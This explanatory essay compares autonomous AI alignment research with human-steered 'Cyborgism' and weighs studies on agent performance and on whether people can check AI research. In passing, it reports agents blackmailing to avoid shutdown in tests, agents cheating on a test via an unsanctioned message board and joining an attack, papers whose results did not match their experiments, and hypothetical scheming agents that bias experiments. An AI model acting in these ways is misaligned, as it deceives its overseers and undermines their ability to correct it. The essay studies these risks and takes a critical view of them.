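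Agents may be better at refining known ideas than at finding new ones. In the August study, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same published technique. But the human proposals weren't clearly more original. AI judges rated the novelty of the agents' winning methods at 39 out of 100 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. Chen and colleagues raised the agents' ratings to 64 and 66 by rejecting proposals that weren't novel enough. In the audits, the more novel method was much safer on power seeking but less safe on sycophancy.

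OpenAI's internal figures, published in November 2026 as *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, are just as uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing complex code for running finished models. Leike had expected the field to automate ordinary engineering first, and even there the agents' success depends heavily on the task.

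Newer models may well do better than the ones Kirgis and colleagues tested. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the evaluation group METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. But when Epoch AI recently tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, none met the standard it sets for its employees, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

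### How much human direction helped

Both Anthropic studies also varied how much direction people gave the agents. In April, Wen and colleagues gave each of nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools for looking inside a model or changing the weight of some training data. A second team of nine got no starting points, and its members soon settled on similar ideas. Its best PGR was almost triple the human baseline, or somewhat under 0.69, compared with 0.97 for the directed team.

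The agents performed worse when they were directed more closely. In preliminary runs, a fixed sequence of steps pushed them into full experiments when a quick test would have shown that an idea didn't work. A list of specific ideas drawn up in advance also hurt their performance, even though Claude had written it.

In August, human direction made no measurable difference. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from one human idea each, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. On jailbreaks, they also gave the five agents in a team five different human ideas, which is closer to the April design. Those teams started with a wider range of methods but lost that advantage within about 20 attempts. By the second half of the runs, nearly all the proposals came from one family of methods, whatever the team had started with.

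These results don't necessarily conflict. April's comparison had only one team of each kind and used a different problem from August's. In August, every team had read a survey of published research, which is full of human ideas. Chen and colleagues therefore say they tested only whether it helps to have a person set the initial direction, not whether human ideas help.

Neither study tests Cyborgism, in which a human operator steers the model throughout. The people in these comparisons gave their input once and then left the agents to work for hours or days. In the August study, the agents could drop the human idea after giving it a fair try. The agents also ran on tuned models rather than base models. Even if a researcher's idea adds nothing at the start, the same researcher might add something useful on the second day, after seeing twenty failed attempts.

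A researcher following the work may not have much to add when a good automatic score already picks out the best attempts. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had more need of such a researcher. They abandoned promising directions too early and persisted with weak ones after bad reviews, and a researcher could have stepped in each time. It is unknown whether that would have rescued either paper, because those agents also worked alone.

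## Autonomy, oversight and which path is safer

Anthropic's agents did best where a computer could score every attempt. Much of alignment research has no such score, so people have to judge it. Leike's plan relies on people judging work that AI systems have done, while Cyborgism relies on one person judging each step as the model writes.

### Can people check the work?

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that people will miss important errors. They consider agents that aren't trying to sabotage anything, and set aside scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective.

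In this version of the plan, people and the current agent study the next, more capable agent and estimate the probability that it isn't scheming. If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy the new agent. Researchers can't safely test the new agent by putting it where it could do serious harm, so they have to use proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much they can infer about the new agent from the results.

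Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and human judgement of it is systematically flawed. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but in alignment an overly optimistic estimate could lead people to deploy a misaligned system before anybody finds the mistake.

Human researchers make such mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why an AI system's would be harder to catch:

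1. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks right to people, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people overlook.
2. Agents make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so tip off the model it is testing.
3. Agents with the same training tend to share the same errors.
4. Agents produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and can't keep track of how all the studies depend on one another.
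5. Methods for aligning a superintelligence may rest on arguments that humans can't follow.

Errors can get through even a good review. Suppose agents produce 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are sound, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the sound ones and 5% of the flawed ones. The reviewer then accepts 9 sound proposals and about 50 flawed ones, so only about 15% of the accepted proposals are sound. A second reviewer with the same error rates would raise this share to about 77% if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, but it would stay at about 15% if the second reviewer accepted the same flawed proposals as the first.

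AI reviewers can miss serious problems when they see only the manuscript. For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had three AI agents write 117 computer science papers. An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave the best agent's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10. Human papers averaged 5.59 if a leading conference had accepted them and 5.34 if it had rejected them. When other AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, the best agent's average fell by 0.85. Depending on the agent, between 5% and 77% of the papers reported results that didn't match the experiments.

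The manuscript-only reviewer would have accepted 76% of the human papers that the conference accepted and 52% of those it rejected. At those rates, only about 1.5% of the proposals accepted in the illustration would be sound, hardly better than picking at random. Reviewers can catch invented results by opening the files, but that wouldn't help them spot a well-run experiment that measures the wrong thing.

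Some evidence also counts against the first of the five reasons. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating) in their two attempts at open-ended research. Their agents started with more appealing claims but replaced them with negative results. This suggests that agents don't always oversell their work, but it doesn't show that reviewers would notice if they did.

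### When the evidence shares a flaw

Even if every paper states its uncertainty carefully, people can combine the papers wrongly. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new agent is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, all ten are wrong about once in ten million cases (0.2¹⁰). If the papers all rest on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, and are otherwise sound, all ten are wrong in 20% of cases.

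Partial overlap is nearly as bad. If the shared assumption has a 10% chance of being false and the rest of each paper's risk is independent, all ten are still wrong about 10% of the time, roughly a million times as often as if all their risks were independent. Bowkis and colleagues also use an example of ten papers, and suggest that all of them might assume the same theory of how AI agents behave.

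*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote couldn't identify which one. These were exam questions rather than research tasks, but the results suggest that adding more AI reviewers may help much less than it seems.

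### Replies from Leike and Carlsmith

Leike had taken a more hopeful view in January 2026, in *Alignment is not solved*. He conceded that Anthropic hadn't made much progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite spending a good part of 2025 on them. But he argued that researchers can already measure progress in several areas, for example with PGR or automated audits. In other areas, he suggested, people could filter the agents' results and have the agents repeat the most interesting experiments many times. He added that decisions based on research taste take up a very small part of his team's research time, so automating the engineering would help a great deal even if people kept making those decisions.

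Repeating an experiment protects against accidents, but ten copies of a model that share a false assumption may all confirm it. Jacob Pfau, who later co-authored the paper with Bowkis, made a similar objection in the comments. He argued that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. He also thought that research involves fuzzy judgements throughout, even in choosing what to plot, so people can't pick them out and check them separately.

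Leike agreed that shared errors were a worry. He expected a period in which agents would do more and more of the work while people still evaluated the important results and could change the agents' instructions when they saw a recurring error. He thought most of the small judgement calls didn't matter much. He also said developers could get agents to human level by training them on data from alignment researchers, without the agents having to go far beyond human ability.

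His first reply works only for errors that people can see, so it doesn't answer Bowkis and colleagues' main argument. His point about small judgements is stronger, since many choices in a study could be wrong without changing its conclusion. Neither side has measured how many of these choices affect the conclusion.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests first automating research that experiments or formal proofs can check. Humans have a good record of judging such research, but a rather poor one with conceptual research, such as philosophy, where people can only think and argue. Carlsmith would then use a great deal of the automated research to improve ways of checking conceptual work. Agents could, for instance, run many experiments on how AI can help human reviewers, or on how to read a model's internal workings.

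Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building a human-level alignment researcher won't require major ideas that nobody can test. But he accepts that the overall case for a system's safety is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk. Bowkis and colleagues expect some of the worst errors to occur in that step. Carlsmith's order of work therefore postpones this problem, though people might have much better tools by the time they face it.

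### The ignorant client

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, was more pessimistic in March 2023. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, he compared the people in charge to the client in a comedy video who asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular, some in green ink. He argued that clients who don't understand a subject can't tell an expert from a confident fraud. They also may not notice when the work has failed, so they can't improve it by trial and error. Wentworth advised anyone hoping to hand alignment over to AI to learn more about the hard parts of the problem first, and thought even partial understanding would help.

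A later reviewer of the post replied that judging an idea is easier than inventing it, as Leike had argued in 2022. But the reviewer thought outsourcing could work only if people moved slowly and reflected on each proposal, because a reckless company might well follow reckless advice from its own AI.

Wentworth's objection applies to Cyborgism too, since an operator who doesn't understand alignment can't steer a model towards a solution.

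### Does Cyborgism escape the problem?

Cyborgism only partly avoids the risk of selecting research that looks right to humans but is wrong. An operator who keeps the best of 100 continuations is also selecting for what looks right, and a persuasive mistake can survive that selection as easily as a good idea. After spending days on an argument and growing attached to it, the operator may even be a worse judge than an outside reviewer. All the text also comes from one model and one person's choices, so its errors may be closely related.

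Cyborgism has two advantages. Nobody has trained a base model to win human approval, so any pressure in that direction comes mainly from the operator's choices. The operator also reads each step of an argument before building on it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that one researcher using agents can produce more than they can review, so nobody takes even a first look at some of the work. Cyborgism avoids this problem, but it does so by producing much less.

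A compromise is to let agents do the work and have a person choose the direction at intervals. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă et al., 2026) describes such a system for other sciences. Agents test one hypothesis on their own, and a scientist then selects, edits or replaces the next one. The system saves every step, and separate audit agents answer the scientist's questions about the record. On a protein prediction task, an expert-steered run did better than an autonomous one. In Anthropic's August study, by contrast, a human idea at the start made no measurable difference. A single comparison can't establish that intervening between rounds caused the improvement, but this kind of intervention is closer to what Cyborgism recommends than anything Anthropic tried.

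Queen and colleagues also tested ways of checking the system's work. Scientists who worked with audit agents found 14 times as many valid errors as those who reviewed the work by hand. The agents also exposed a real problem: the system had gained access to test data while developing a model. This is good evidence that AI can help people check AI research. But in the controlled tests the researchers had inserted the errors themselves, so they knew what counted as an error, whereas Bowkis and colleagues worry most about errors that nobody knows how to recognise.

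They propose a test that could compare the two plans more directly. Non-experts would work with agents on research problems solved too recently for the solutions to be in the model's training data. The researchers would vary how people and agents divided and reviewed the work, then record how often each arrangement reached the correct result. For example, one team could steer a model throughout, while another reviewed finished work. In a second test, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another would try to find them with AI help. This would show which kinds of error get past which kinds of review.

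### Is delegation itself dangerous?

In *Cyborgism*, NicholasKees and janus also objected that using an agent lets a second set of preferences influence the research. This objection would hold even if people could check every result. It causes no immediate trouble if the agent's preferences match its users'. But the agent's preferences are nearly always inside a neural network, where people can't inspect them, and could steer the work without anyone noticing.

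Leike answered in January that people will be able to read and understand what a human-level automated researcher does, because alignment research is their area of expertise. He admitted that current methods won't work the same way once models act in ways people can't understand, but he left that problem to the automated researcher.

But reading an agent's work doesn't necessarily reveal its preferences, because an agent with a hidden aim could run nine honest experiments and bias the tenth. Leike's case for trusting agents therefore also depends on evidence about their behaviour. He reported that simple changes to training had essentially eliminated one class of misbehaviour, which included blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, in Anthropic's tests from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Automated audits also found that other companies' models had improved. When a reader suggested that the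 training changes might treat only the symptoms, Leike pointed to other evidence, including tools for examining models' internals and the experience of millions of users. He added that researchers have had to push models hard to make them misaligned, and have then been able to train the misalignment away.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on a test, and hundreds joined an attack on another company, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to Greenblatt's summary, the investigators found the agents' motives in the agents' written reasoning. This supports Leike's claim that people can read such systems, but the investigators found the motives only after the attack.

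Carlsmith takes the possibility of scheming seriously but doesn't give up on delegation. Like Leike, he thinks agents could work on limited, short-term tasks, and so might not need the long-term goals that would give them a reason to scheme. Developers can also look for scheming and try to train it away. As a last resort, they could give agents that might be scheming work that people can check very thoroughly, while blocking other ways for the agents to do harm. He says this option should scare us, and that the first response should be to look for a different plan.

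Cyborgism looks safer on this question, as long as only the person directs the work. A base model that continues a paragraph and stops has far fewer chances to act on a hidden aim than an agent that works for days with access to computers.

### Which plan would speed up capabilities more?

Cyborgism's proponents thought their weakest point was that capabilities researchers could use the same tools. They hoped a better aid to thinking would benefit alignment more, because they saw capabilities research as advancing mostly by trial and error and alignment research as wordier and more philosophical. They also considered avoiding public demonstrations and keeping the tools hard to use. But they expected these barriers to become less effective as the tools became more useful, and said they would have to be willing to abandon the project. If they gave in to the temptation to automate the human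 operator, their work would become ordinary capabilities research.

Leike's plan carries a larger risk of this kind, because much of what it automates is the same engineering that makes AI more powerful. In 2022 he admitted that an automated alignment researcher might speed up capabilities more than alignment, but argued that machine learning research would probably be automated anyway, in which case his project wouldn't change the overall pace. He was right about the automation. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of the research code at Anthropic, and Leike warned that capabilities might soon improve so quickly that little time would be left to align superintelligence. But his argument is a weaker defence for Anthropic and OpenAI than for an outside research group, because both companies are helping to automate the research.

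Safety depends more on the speed of alignment research relative to capabilities research than on its absolute speed. Suppose alignment needs ten more years of work at the present pace and dangerous AI is eight years away. If automation makes both kinds of research four times faster, alignment takes two and a half years and dangerous AI arrives in two. Alignment would be finished in time only if its speed-up were more than 1.25 times that of capabilities.

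Now suppose people use only tools that leave most of the important thinking to them. Wentworth, in a second post that March, found it plausible that such tools could double the pace of research on the hard problems, or at best make it five to ten times faster. Doubling it would cut the ten years to five. That is soon enough if capabilities research continues at its old pace, but three years too late if other developers automate and reach dangerous AI in two. (Wentworth also doubted that most people who wanted to build the tools knew enough about the hard problems to build the right ones. He compared them to founders who sell laboratory equipment without ever having worked in a laboratory.)

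Cyborgism depends heavily on other developers holding back. Carlsmith considers such restraint extremely important under either plan, because rushing to automate alignment research while AI capabilities advance quickly would be very dangerous. But he doubts that the world can manage a long pause, which is a large part of why he wants to automate alignment research. The leading companies are already automating their own research, so people who steer every step would probably fall behind, even if each piece of their work were safer.
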